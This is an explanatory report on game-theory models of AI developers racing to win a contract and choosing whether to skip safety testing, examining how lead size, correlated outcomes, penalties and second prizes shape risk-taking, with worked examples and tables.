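# Correlated risk and lead size in races between AI developers over safety shortcuts

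## Safe and risky development as bets on winning a race

Companies that develop advanced AI models compete to release the most capable one, and each decides how much testing and other safety work to finish before moving on to the next model. Skipping some of that work can save time, but it can also backfire and slow the company down overall. Economists and AI researchers analyse this decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, the decision depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, how strongly the rivals' gambles tend to succeed or fail together, and how many rivals there are.

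Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are competing for a contract that a large customer will give to whichever has the better model at the end of the year. The other will get nothing. Alder is three weeks ahead. Each developer can complete its safety work before training its next model, in which case it knows fairly well where it will stand in December. Skipping the work gains it weeks if nothing goes wrong. But if the new model leaks users' data through a flaw that earlier tests would have caught, its engineers have to repair it while the rival carries on.

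Alder is the *leader*, the developer that is ahead when the two choose their strategies, and Birch is the *laggard*. The *safe strategy* is to complete the safety work, which makes the result predictable. Alder tests first and arrives in December about where it expected. The *risky strategy*, or *shortcut*, leaves out safety work, so the result may be much better or much worse. Birch skips the tests and ends the year either two months further ahead or two months further back. In this example, the results of a shortcut follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six weeks, so about two-thirds of them fall within six weeks of the average.

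The *lead*, d, is the ratio of the leader's head start to that standard deviation. A three-week head start and a standard deviation of six weeks give d = 0.5. The ratio matters more than the number of weeks because a three-week head start is almost certain to hold if shortcuts shift the result by days, but is easily lost if they shift it by months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of rivalry between two countries, compares the frontrunner's advantage with technological uncertainty in much the same way.

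The *mean advantage*, m, is how much further a developer gets on average with the shortcut than with the safe strategy, in the same units as the lead. A shortcut that saves a week and a half on average has m = 0.25. If repairs take more time on average than the developer saved, m is negative.

### Why a prize for rank rewards spread

Suppose the shortcut has no mean advantage, so that m = 0. If the customer paid both developers in proportion to the quality of their models, neither would have a reason to take it, because the good and bad results would cancel out. Under the all-or-nothing contract, Birch is certain to lose if both developers play safe, because it stays behind. A bad result from a shortcut therefore leaves Birch no worse off, while a result more than three weeks better than average wins it the contract. On the bell curve above, that happens 31 percent of the time. Birch would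 even accept a shortcut that sets it back on average, because with m = −0.25 it still wins 23 percent of the time, compared with zero if it plays safe.

The same bell curve applies to Alder, but Alder has a lead to lose. If Birch plays safe, Alder is certain to win by playing safe too, while taking a shortcut lowers its chance of winning to 69 percent. Even a shortcut that speeds Alder up on average, with m = 0.25, would lower that chance to 77 percent. So far, both developers have compared their options only by the chance of winning, without considering whether skipping the tests is good engineering.

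Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, find that, as a general rule, a contestant in a weak position should make its performance as variable as possible, and one in a strong position should make it as steady as possible. In some cases, when the position is neither very weak nor very strong, an intermediate amount of variability is best. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half of the contestants win a prize, and a steadier one is better when more than half do. With two developers and one prize, exactly half win, so neither approach has this advantage. If Alder and Birch were level and m were zero, each would win half the time whatever either of them did. Variability would affect their chances only if one of them had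 a lead.

Few real markets leave the runner-up with nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for this by giving the winner of a safe race a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. This consolation prize does not by itself change Birch's choice, because a developer that can only win or lose still does best by making a win as likely as possible, however small W is. The prize starts to matter once the shortcut carries a separate penalty, such as a fine, because a better chance of winning may not be worth the fine when W is small. Paying developers according to the margin between them would change more, since the loser would then receive less after a heavy defeat than after a narrow one.

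### Best replies and equilibria

Whether a shortcut pays also depends on what the rival does. With d = 0.5, m = 0 and unrelated results, Alder's chances of winning the contract are these:

| | Birch plays safe | Birch takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Alder plays safe | 100% | 69% |
| Alder takes the shortcut | 69% | 64% |

The last figure is the lowest because two unrelated gambles scatter the gap between the developers more widely than one does.

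A *best reply* is the strategy that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If Birch takes the shortcut, Alder's best reply is to play safe, which gives it a 69 percent chance of winning instead of 64. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Here, Alder plays safe and Birch takes the shortcut, because Birch's chance would fall from 31 percent to zero if it played safe too. Developers could reach an equilibrium without calculating these chances. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races, suggests that teams could drift to one as each repeatedly reduces its safety a little in response to the others.

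Some contests have no resting point of this kind. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, imagines two laboratories that each pick a ceramic material from which to make a better superconductor. Whether a material works doesn't depend on the laboratory, so two laboratories that pick the same material succeed or fail together. A laboratory that is well ahead wants to pick the same material as its rival, because then the gap cannot close. The one behind wants to pick a different material. If either laboratory's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If the two materials are equally promising, each laboratory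 picks each material half the time. Cabral compares the leader's strategy to a two-boat sailing race, in which the boat in front copies the other's moves.

### Three meanings of "correlated risk"

Correlated risk can mean progress that moves together, as with the superconductor laboratories. The *outcome correlation*, ρ, measures how closely two developers' progress moves together when both take the shortcut, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Suppose Alder and Birch both skip their tests to rush out models built with the same published training method. Both leap ahead if the method works and stall if it doesn't. Their safety failures can still be unrelated, because each stores customers' data in its own way and either may leak without the other. The harm can also be limited to one developer, if the one that leaks pays the compensation and its rival loses nothing.

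Two developers' failures can be correlated even when their progress is not. Suppose Alder and Birch use quite different training methods, so knowing one's speed doesn't help predict the other's, but both drop their own checks and rely on a filter from the same supplier. A flaw in the filter then makes both fail in the same week, after the customer has awarded the contract, and each refunds its own users. The *failure correlation*, φ, measures how closely such failures coincide when both developers take the shortcut. *A Game of Competition for Risk* (2023) formally models two players that each set their own probability of failure, as an insurer does when it lowers its premiums to attract customers. The prize goes to the player that took the higher risk among those that did not fail. Failures may be positively or negatively correlated, but each player is penalized only for its own.

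The last meaning concerns who is harmed. A *private setback* is a failure that harms only the developer that took the shortcut. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used private setbacks in their laboratory game, so a participant who chose unsafe development raised only their own chance of a setback. A *shared disaster* harms every developer, whoever caused it, and requires neither of the two correlations. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, for example, each team's capability is independent of the others', and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so two failures can never coincide. Yet if the winner's AI fails, every team ends up with nothing.

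A high outcome correlation lets a leader protect its position by copying the laggard. A high failure correlation makes it likely that when one developer fails, a rival fails too. When disasters are shared, a developer that does all its safety work still bears the risk from one that does not. Observers may find it hard to distinguish the three in practice. A flaw in a common training method can raise both correlations at once, and a failure that forces a developer to retrain its model also shows up as slow progress.

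### Where the ideas come from

The study of prizes for rank began with Lazear and Rosen (1981), whose *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* analysed firms that pay workers by their rank among colleagues instead of by their output. Economists who studied research races between firms asked what kind of project a firm would choose. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, showed that when invention dates are symmetrically distributed, firms in a winner-takes-all patent race never choose safer research than society would want and may choose riskier research. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* added that, in a race between two firms, the follower is more likely than the leader to take the riskier path. Cabral observed that several papers on project choice, including de Meza and Klette's, had ignored correlation between rivals, and he studied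 it himself. Three years later, Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader of an endless race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, then combined the lead and the correlation in a two-player contest, which is the basic model for the choices Alder and Birch face.

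Models of AI races kept the prize from older tournament models and added the possibility of disaster, but in many of them the shortcut gives a certain gain in speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score equals its capability minus its safety level, so each unit of safety it gives up always moves it forward by one unit. In the experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han, unsafe development always advances a player 1.5 steps a round, compared with 1 step for safe development. The danger in both cases lies in what may happen after the race, so the shortcut appeals to any developer that considers the speed worth the danger. If the gain in speed is itself uncertain, as in the older tournament models, the shortcut appeals most to a developer that is losing.

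### What the basic model leaves out

Developers in the basic model choose how much risk to take but not how hard to work. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose both and found an equilibrium with too much risk and little effort. Extra work has less effect on the result when luck plays a larger part. Hvide's remedy was to give the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which is more suitable for an office than for a technology race.

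The example also leaves out secrecy, since Alder and Birch both know that the head start is three weeks, whereas real developers have to guess. Researchers disagree about whether better information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond. Teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, while firms in the Fudenberg and Koh model watch each other and can change speed at any time. The better guide to the effects of secrecy therefore depends on how quickly developers can react to what they learn.

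The two developers also cannot make a deal. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms may hold back without one if a shared disaster is likely enough, but an agreement could make them hold back more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares three competing laboratories with three under a common rule. The competing laboratories take 18 months to go from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while those under the rule take 69 months. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the gap between the two figures deserves more weight than either figure. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

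## How the size of the lead changes the choice when outcomes are independent

In Nieken and Sliwka's model, two contestants choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. One of them may start with a lead, and whoever finishes ahead wins the only prize. Both contestants know the safe strategy's result in advance, while the risky strategy's result follows a normal distribution, the bell curve from the Alder and Birch example. The two risky results can have any degree of correlation, and the simplest case is independence (ρ = 0).

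Each developer wants only to maximize its chance of winning. The leader's chance depends on the average gap between the two at the end of the year and on how much luck spreads the gap around that average. The leader wins with probability Φ(x), where x is the average gap divided by the spread and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below x. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(0.5) is 69 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(2) is 98 percent. The formulas and worked figures below are original calculations from this set-up, not quoted from the paper.

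| Leader | Laggard | Average gap | Spread of the gap | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | d | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | Shortcut | d − m | 1 | Φ(d − m) |
| Shortcut | Safe | d + m | 1 | Φ(d + m) |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | d | √2 | Φ(d/√2) |

If only Birch takes the shortcut, it gains m on average, so the average gap shrinks to d − m. If only Alder does, the average gap grows to d + m. If both do, their average gains cancel and the average gap is d again, but the gap now depends on two random results. Because these results are independent, their variances add, giving the gap a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With d = 0.5 and m = 0, the formulas give the 69 and 64 percent in the earlier table for Alder and Birch.

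### The laggard's choice

If the shortcut is no worse on average than safe work (m ≥ 0), Birch takes it whatever Alder does. If Alder plays safe, Birch cannot win by playing safe too, but wins with probability 1 − Φ(d − m) by taking the shortcut. If Alder takes the shortcut, Birch can win by playing safe only if Alder's shortcut goes badly enough to erase its lead, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(d + m). Taking the shortcut too raises Birch's chance to 1 − Φ(d/√2), because d/√2 is smaller than d + m. With d = 0.5 and m = 0.1, for example, Birch wins the contract against Alder's shortcut 27 percent of the time by playing safe and 36 percent of the time by taking the shortcut too.

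A negative m, which means the shortcut is slower on average, complicates the argument a little. If Alder gambled, Birch would do better with the safe strategy when m was below −0.29d. But Alder does better with the safe strategy whatever Birch does. Birch therefore does better to gamble, because gambling is its only chance of winning against a safe leader.

### The leader's choice

Since Birch will gamble, Alder has to compare only two of the four chances: Φ(d − m) if it plays safe and Φ(d/√2) if it takes the shortcut too. Φ rises with the number inside it, so playing safe is better when

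d − m > d/√2

d(1 − 1/√2) > m

d > m/(1 − 1/√2) = (2 + √2)m ≈ 3.41m.

The second line shows Alder's trade-off. If it plays safe, it gives up the mean advantage m that Birch gains. If it gambles, it keeps pace on average, but the extra scatter hurts it as much as losing 29 percent of its lead would. That loss grows with the lead, so scatter hurts more than forgoing m when the lead is long and less when it is short.

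Suppose m = 0.1. In the example, where the standard deviation is six weeks, the shortcut then saves about four days on average. The threshold is a lead of 0.34, or about two weeks.

| Lead (d) | Head start in weeks | Leader's chance if it plays safe | Leader's chance if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.34 | 2.0 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 65.5% | 63.8% |
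| 1.0 | 6.0 | 81.6% | 76.0% |

With its three-week head start, Alder plays safe. With an eight-day head start it would gamble, although it would gain only 1.6 percentage points by doing so. A leader whose head start is smaller than m is in a worse position still, because playing safe makes it the underdog.

The lead Alder needs for playing safe to be the better choice rises in proportion to m, the shortcut's mean advantage. If m is zero, any lead is enough, which is why Alder played safe in the original example. If m is 0.25, the lead has to exceed 0.85, or about five weeks. Alder's lead is only three weeks, so it does better by taking the shortcut, winning 64 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. If Birch played safe, taking the shortcut would be a mistake, because Alder would be certain to win by playing safe too.

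Other tournament models also have leaders that gamble. *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012) models two competitors and predicts when leaders, as well as trailers, deliberately choose risky tactics. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), which models more than two investment funds, the interim leader minimises its risk only if its lead is large enough. The paper's conclusion that all the strategic behaviour should come from the leader also fits the two-developer case when m is zero or more, because Birch's choice never varies and only Alder's depends on the size of the gap.

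### Shortcuts of different sizes

The sharp switch at a lead of 3.41m comes partly from the assumption that a developer does either all of its safety work or none of it. In practice, it could skip, for example, a quarter of the tests. If a partial shortcut brings the same fraction of the full shortcut's mean advantage and standard deviation, Birch still does best by taking the full shortcut. Alder's best fraction is m/(d − m), or the full shortcut if its lead d is below 2m.

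With m = 0.1 and d = 0.5, Alder would skip a quarter of the work and win 66.0 percent of the time, slightly more than the 65.5 percent it would win if it skipped nothing. At d = 1 it would skip about a ninth, the kind of intermediate choice that Tsetlin and colleagues describe. A leader that can choose how much work to skip therefore gradually skips less as its lead grows, but it always skips some as long as doing so helps on average.

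### Whether a laggard has nothing to lose

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, give the usual reason for a late gamble: participants who are behind at the final stage have "nothing to lose". This is literally true in the basic model. If Birch is already three weeks behind and takes a shortcut that sets it back another six weeks on average (m = −1), it still wins the contract 6.7 percent of the time.

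This result depends on safe development being perfectly predictable. Real projects run late even when developers test everything, so a laggard that plays safe may still win because the leader is late. Suppose the safe result also varies, independently for each developer, with a standard deviation of three weeks, half that of the risky result. Birch will then accept the shortcut with m = −1 only if it is more than about ten weeks behind. For a milder shortcut that sets it back by a week and a half on average (m = −0.25), the threshold is two and a half weeks.

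The same change makes leaders somewhat more willing to take a shortcut. The safe strategy no longer fully protects Alder from luck, so the lead it needs before it prefers to play safe rises from 3.41m to 4.77m. The laggard still prefers a shortcut when m is zero or more, and the leader still prefers safety when m is zero. But it is no longer true that a laggard will take any shortcut, however bad it is and however narrow the gap.

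### When the shortcut itself costs something

A shortcut may also cost the developer money through fines, compensation to users or the loss of other customers. Let k be the average cost as a share of the prize, and assume again that safe results are certain. Suppose Alder plays safe. If Birch also plays safe, it wins nothing and pays nothing. If Birch gambles, it wins with probability 1 − Φ(d − m) and pays k on average, so it stops gambling once its chance of winning falls below k.

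With k = 0.05 and m = 0, the laggard gives up the shortcut at leads above 1.64, or just under ten weeks in the example. Raising k to 0.20, or 20 percent of the prize, lowers that limit to 0.84, about five weeks. A laggard that is far behind is the easiest to deter because its gamble is worth little. One that is close behind has a nearly even chance of winning with the shortcut, so only a very large penalty would deter it.

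Much smaller costs deter leaders than laggards. With m = 0.1, gambling never improves Alder's chance by more than four percentage points, even when the two are almost level. A cost of 5 percent of the prize is therefore enough to make Alder play safe at every lead, while Birch still gambles unless it is more than ten weeks behind. A modest fine could stop leaders from gambling but leave most of the gambling by laggards in place.

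If Birch would go bankrupt without the contract, it would pay a fine for skipping tests only if it won. The gamble is then worth the chance of winning multiplied by what is left of the prize after the fine. That is more than zero for any fine smaller than the prize, so such a fine would not deter Birch, whatever the size of the lead. A penalty due before the result, or a deposit that Birch forfeits when it skips the tests, would not have this weakness.

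Costs also make a bargain possible. Without them, Alder and Birch cannot jointly gain by agreeing to finish their tests, because whatever one adds to its chance of winning, the other loses. With d = 0.5, m = 0 and k = 0.05, Birch's gamble lowers Alder's expected payoff by 31 percent of the prize but raises Birch's by only 26 percent. If Alder paid Birch any amount between those two to finish its tests, both would be better off.

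### When staying in the race costs something

A cost for taking the shortcut can persuade a laggard to return to safe work, but a cost for competing at all has a different effect. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies a contest between two players who pay a running cost for as long as they compete. Each can advance at a steady rate, make a risky move with independent results, or leave for good. At every moment, the player in front has a fixed chance of succeeding and taking the prize.

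In the equilibria Liu describes, the follower makes the risky move, however low its average return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. If it stayed in and played safe, the leader could play safe too and hold the gap constant until it won, so the follower would be bearing the running cost of a race it was certain to lose. A larger prize relative to the running cost keeps the follower in longer. When the risky move is no better on average than the safe one, a lower average return or a smaller spread makes the follower drop out sooner. As the spread shrinks towards zero, even a slight lead drives the follower out, because its only reason to stay was the hope of a lucky result.

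In Liu's model, the leader rejects any shortcut whose mean return is no higher than that of safe progress, and always takes one whose return is high enough for its spread. For shortcuts between these extremes, the pattern is the reverse of the one-shot model's. The leader plays safe when the follower is close and gambles when the follower is about to drop out, because a good result would then remove the follower and secure the prize, while a bad one would probably not let the follower catch up.

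The two models imply the same choice for a laggard that stays in the race but opposite choices for a leader with a moderately good shortcut. Nieken and Sliwka's contestants cannot leave, so a leader with a long lead cannot drive its rival out and gains nothing from more variable results. Liu's leader can end the contest early by driving its rival out. Which model applies depends on whether a developer that falls far behind would give up. Liu proves uniqueness only within a broad family of well-behaved equilibria, so the proof does not rule out other behaviour.

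### What a second prize changes

A second prize changes Birch's choice only if the shortcut also has a cost, k. If the runner-up receives a share s of the first prize, winning is worth only 1 − s more than losing, so Birch takes the shortcut only if its chance of winning exceeds k/(1 − s).

The figures for k = 0.05 and m = 0 show that the effect is small unless the second prize is large.

| Second prize as a share of the first | Chance of winning that makes the gamble worthwhile | Lead above which the laggard plays safe | In weeks |
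|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.64 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 7.7 |
| 80% | 25% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If contestants do not know who is ahead, a customer who wants a solution quickly may have its own reason to offer a second prize. In Suzuki (2010), *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, each contestant knows its own ability to solve a problem but not its rivals', and chooses a safe or a risky method. Giving everything to the winner can lead to so much risk-taking that the solution arrives later than it would under milder competition.

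Liu also finds that the division of prizes that brings success soonest depends on the budget. If the money cannot keep both players in the contest indefinitely, the winner should get all of it. With a larger budget, the designer should make the two prizes nearly equal, so that neither player leaves. Nearly equal prizes may favor speed over caution, since the follower in Liu's basic contest gambles for as long as it stays. A second prize that pays the follower's running costs could prolong the gambling.

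The customer could avoid this by offering the runner-up a smaller contract on the condition that it has completed its safety tests. Birch would then forfeit the smaller contract by taking the shortcut, so it would have something to lose even if the shortcut had no other downside. Birch plays safe if the smaller contract's value, as a share of the main one's, is greater than Birch's chance of winning by gambling. With m = 0, the smaller contract would have to be worth at least 31 percent of the main one if Alder were three weeks ahead, but only 5 percent if Alder were ten weeks ahead.

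## How correlated outcomes change the choice

If Alder and Birch build on the same published training method, the results of their shortcuts are no longer independent. The correlation changes only one of the leader's four chances of winning, the one for the case where both developers take the shortcut. With an outcome correlation of ρ, that chance is

Φ(d/√(2(1 − ρ))).

When ρ = 0, this equals Φ(d/√2), as before. The formulas and worked figures that follow are again this report's own calculations, based on Nieken and Sliwka's set-up.

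### Why two gambles can cancel

The result of each developer's shortcut has a part that both developers share, such as whether the published method works, and a separate part, such as whether Alder's engineers make a mistake in applying it. If each result has a total variance of 1, the shared part has a variance of ρ and the separate part has a variance of 1 − ρ. The shared part moves both developers by the same number of weeks, so it doesn't change the gap between them. The two separate parts give the gap a variance of 2(1 − ρ).

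In the example, each shortcut has a standard deviation of six weeks. If the two shortcuts are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 8.5 weeks. This falls to 6 weeks at ρ = 0.5 and 2.7 weeks at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the gap does not change. Both models may turn out far better or worse than expected, but Alder still finishes exactly three weeks ahead and wins the contract.

### The turning point at one half

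Suppose first that the shortcut has no mean advantage (m = 0) and that Birch takes it. Alder wins with probability Φ(d) if it plays safe and Φ(d/√(2(1 − ρ))) if it also takes the shortcut. The second probability is higher when √(2(1 − ρ)) < 1, that is, when ρ > ½, whatever the size of the lead. At ρ = ½, the part of each developer's outcome that the other doesn't share has half the variance of a full gamble, so the gap has the same variance with two shortcuts as with one.

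When the correlation is below one half, the results are the same as in the independent case. Alder plays safe, Birch takes the shortcut, and with a three-week lead Alder wins 69 percent of the time.

When ρ is above one half, Alder wants to copy Birch. At ρ = 0.9, if Birch takes the shortcut, taking it too raises Alder's chance of winning from 69 to 87 percent. But if Birch expects Alder to take the shortcut, Birch does better by playing safe, which gives it a 31 percent chance of winning instead of 13 percent. If Birch plays safe, Alder wants to play safe as well, because its lead is then certain to hold. And if Alder plays safe, Birch wants to take the shortcut again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each developer choosing at random between the shortcut and playing safe.

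Cabral's two superconductor laboratories face the same conflict, except that the laggard there escapes it by choosing a different gamble. Here, Birch can differ from a gambling leader only by finishing its safety work. A real laggard might look for a different research path instead, and *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* treats correlation as something contestants can change.

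The turning point is lower if safe development is also somewhat unpredictable, because developing safely then protects the leader less. If each developer's safe result varies independently with a standard deviation of three weeks, Alder starts to prefer copying at ρ = 0.375.

### How often each developer gambles

In the mixed equilibrium, Alder gambles just often enough that Birch does equally well by gambling or playing safe. With a three-week lead and ρ = 0.9, Birch gains 30.9 percentage points by gambling if Alder plays safe, and loses 17.7 points by gambling if Alder gambles too. These effects cancel if Alder gambles with probability 30.9/(30.9 + 17.7), or 0.64. Alder loses 30.9 points by gambling if Birch plays safe and gains 17.7 if Birch gambles too, so Birch also gambles with probability 0.64. In this equilibrium, Alder wins 80 percent of the time.

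The table gives the equilibrium for a three-week lead (d = 0.5) and no mean advantage.

| Outcome correlation (ρ) | Leader's chance if both gamble | Probability that the leader gambles | Probability that the laggard gambles | Leader's chance in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 0 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.51 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 71% |
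| 0.75 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 85% |

The leader, Alder, never gambles when the correlation ρ is below one half. It almost always gambles just above one half, and does so less often as the correlation rises further. Just above one half, being copied barely reduces Birch's chance of winning, so Alder has to copy nearly every time to deter Birch from gambling. At ρ = 1, being copied leaves Birch with no chance of winning, so a 50% chance of being copied is enough to deter it.

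Near the jump at one half, a leader loses little by making the wrong choice. At ρ = 0.51, copying improves Alder's chance against a gambling Birch by less than a fifth of a percentage point. No developer is likely to know the correlation to within a few hundredths. The model's prediction is more useful at high correlations, where the choice makes a much bigger difference.

A longer lead makes both developers more cautious when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.9, each gambles with probability 0.90 if the lead is four days (d = 0.1), 0.64 if it is three weeks and 0.52 if it is six weeks (d = 1). With a four-day lead, Birch gains 46 points by gambling if Alder plays safe and loses 5 if Alder also gambles. With a six-week lead, Birch would gain 16 or lose 15, so Alder would have to gamble only about half the time to cancel Birch's expected gain from gambling.

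This describes companies even if they do not toss coins, as long as each is unsure what the other will do and neither sees a better option. But the probabilities have to be exact. If Birch noticed that Alder copied 70 percent of the time instead of 64, Birch should never gamble.

When m = 0, a high correlation never lowers the average number of shortcuts below its level with independent results, where exactly one developer takes the shortcut. Just above the turning point, both developers nearly always take it. At ρ = 0.9, both take it 40 percent of the time, only one does 46 percent of the time, and neither does 13 percent of the time, for an average of 1.27 shortcuts. The average falls back to one only at ρ = 1.

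### When one developer can watch the other

The mixed equilibrium assumes that the developers choose at the same time. If Alder can see what Birch is doing and still has time to respond, it can copy Birch's choice. Birch will still take the shortcut, because if it plays safe, Alder will too, and Birch is then certain to lose. Alder copies the shortcut and wins 87 percent of the time at ρ = 0.9. If Birch can see Alder's choice first, Birch does the opposite and Alder wins only 69 percent of the time.

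| Who chooses last (d = 0.5, m = 0, ρ = 0.9) | Leader's chance | Average number of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 87% | 2 |
| Neither, because both choose at once | 80% | 1.27 |
| The laggard | 69% | 1 |

The leader therefore has a reason to watch its rival closely, and the laggard has a reason to hide its plans. Greater openness can also increase risk-taking if it mainly helps the leader see what the laggard is doing. When m is zero and the correlation is below one half, the order makes no difference, because Birch gambles and Alder plays safe either way.

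Sailing offers a real example of a leader that can watch and copy its rival. Boats that stay close together get much the same wind, so a leader that matches its rival's turns keeps its lead whether the wind improves or drops. Jan-Michael Ross and Dmitry Sharapov, who study business strategy, used head-to-head races from the 2011–2012 America's Cup World Series to examine how well this "follow the follower" strategy worked under different environmental and competitive conditions. In an interview with Imperial College London, they compared sailing with business, where companies often can't wait for uncertainty to clear up before they act. Similarly, the model's leader has to copy the shortcut before anyone knows whether it works.

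Copying may be harder for a developer than for a sailor. According to an Imperial College London article about the same research, a company can respond quickly to a rival's move into a new region if it already has the right distribution network. By the same reasoning, Alder could match Birch's shortcut only if it had the staff and computing power to use the same training method before December. If switching took six months, Alder would have to choose without knowing the result of copying, which would come too late for the contract.

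The sailing comparison fits a contest between two rivals for one prize. As the article points out, imitation may be the wrong strategy if absolute performance matters more than rank. A customer that paid for quality would not reward Alder for having a bad result at the same time as Birch.

Basak and Makarov (2011), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, study a related case in which two fund managers compete for clients' money and can adjust their investments continuously. The managers are risk-averse, so unlike Alder and Birch, they dislike uncertainty for its own sake. They follow a single equilibrium path instead of gambling on what the other will choose in one decisive round.

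### When the shortcut helps on average

If the mean advantage m is positive, both developers may gamble with certainty. Let s = √(2(1 − ρ)) be the spread of the gap when both take the shortcut. If Birch gambles, Alder prefers the shortcut when d/s > d − m. If Alder gambles, Birch prefers the shortcut when d/s < d + m. The best replies to a safe opponent are the same as before, so Alder plays safe and Birch gambles. These conditions give three possible equilibria when m is positive.

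| Condition | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| d/s is less than d − m | Plays safe | Takes the shortcut |
| d/s is between d − m and d + m | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |
| d/s is greater than d + m | Mixes | Mixes |

The middle row applies because Alder would give up too much speed by playing safe, while the correlation is still too low for Birch to gain by avoiding Alder's choice. With a three-week lead and m = 0.1 (a saving of about four days), both developers gamble whenever the correlation is between 0.22 and 0.65. With m = 0.25 (a week and a half), both gamble at every correlation from zero to 0.78.

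The next table shows how the lead and the correlation combine when m = 0.1.

| Outcome correlation (ρ) | Lead at which the equilibrium changes | Below that lead | Above that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 (2.0 weeks) | Both gamble | Leader safe, laggard gambles |
| 0.25 | 0.55 (3.3 weeks) | Both gamble | Leader safe, laggard gambles |
| 0.4 | 1.15 (6.9 weeks) | Both gamble | Leader safe, laggard gambles |
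| 0.5 | None | Both gamble | Both gamble |
| 0.6 | 0.85 (5.1 weeks) | Both gamble | Both mix |
| 0.75 | 0.24 (1.4 weeks) | Both gamble | Both mix |
| 0.9 | 0.08 (3 days) | Both gamble | Both mix |

The first row reproduces the earlier threshold of 3.41m for independent results. As the correlation rises towards one half, the lead a developer needs before it plays safe grows without limit, because copying the shortcut becomes less dangerous. Above one half, no lead is long enough to make the leader play safe with certainty. A longer lead instead gives the laggard a reason to choose differently from the leader, because being copied hurts it more than missing the mean advantage.

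These results agree with Nieken and Sliwka's main conclusion that risk-taking depends crucially on both the correlation and the size of the lead. With m = 0, the correlation alone determines whether the developers mix, and the lead affects only how often they gamble when they do. Once the shortcut has a mean advantage, the lead also helps determine which of the three equilibria applies.

The leader in Liu's contest takes a risky move if the return is high enough to make it a worthwhile investment in its own right. By contrast, in a single round, Alder gambles only because Birch does.

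In the mixed region, a mean advantage can make the leader gamble more often than the laggard. With a three-week lead, m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the leader, Alder, gambles with probability 0.71 and the laggard, Birch, with probability 0.56. The extra speed makes gambling more tempting for Birch when Alder plays safe, so Alder has to play safe less often to keep Birch indifferent. If the shortcut is slower on average by the same amount (m = −0.1), Alder gambles with probability 0.56 and Birch with probability 0.71.

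A negative m also removes the region where both developers gamble with certainty. The leader plays safe and the laggard gambles until the correlation reaches a threshold above one half. Beyond that threshold, both randomize between playing safe and gambling. With a three-week lead, the threshold is 0.65 for m = −0.1 and 0.78 for m = −0.25. If the correlation is high enough, a leader will therefore sometimes copy even a shortcut that slows it down.

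### How a penalty works when the developers mix

The Imperial College London article also warns that imitation may not suit a leader if it carries reputational risks. Suppose that taking the shortcut brings either developer a loss equal to 5 percent of the prize, through reputational damage or a fine, with a three-week lead, m = 0 and ρ = 0.9. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader's probability of gambling falls from 0.64 to 0.53, but the laggard's rises to 0.74, so the average number of shortcuts stays at 1.27.

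The laggard gambles more because the cost makes the leader less willing to copy it. Before the leader is again indifferent, the laggard has to gamble often enough to make copying worthwhile despite the cost. The same reasoning applies if only one developer pays:

- If only the leader pays, it gambles as often as before, while the laggard's probability rises to 0.74.
- If only the laggard pays, it gambles as often as before, while the leader's probability falls to 0.53.

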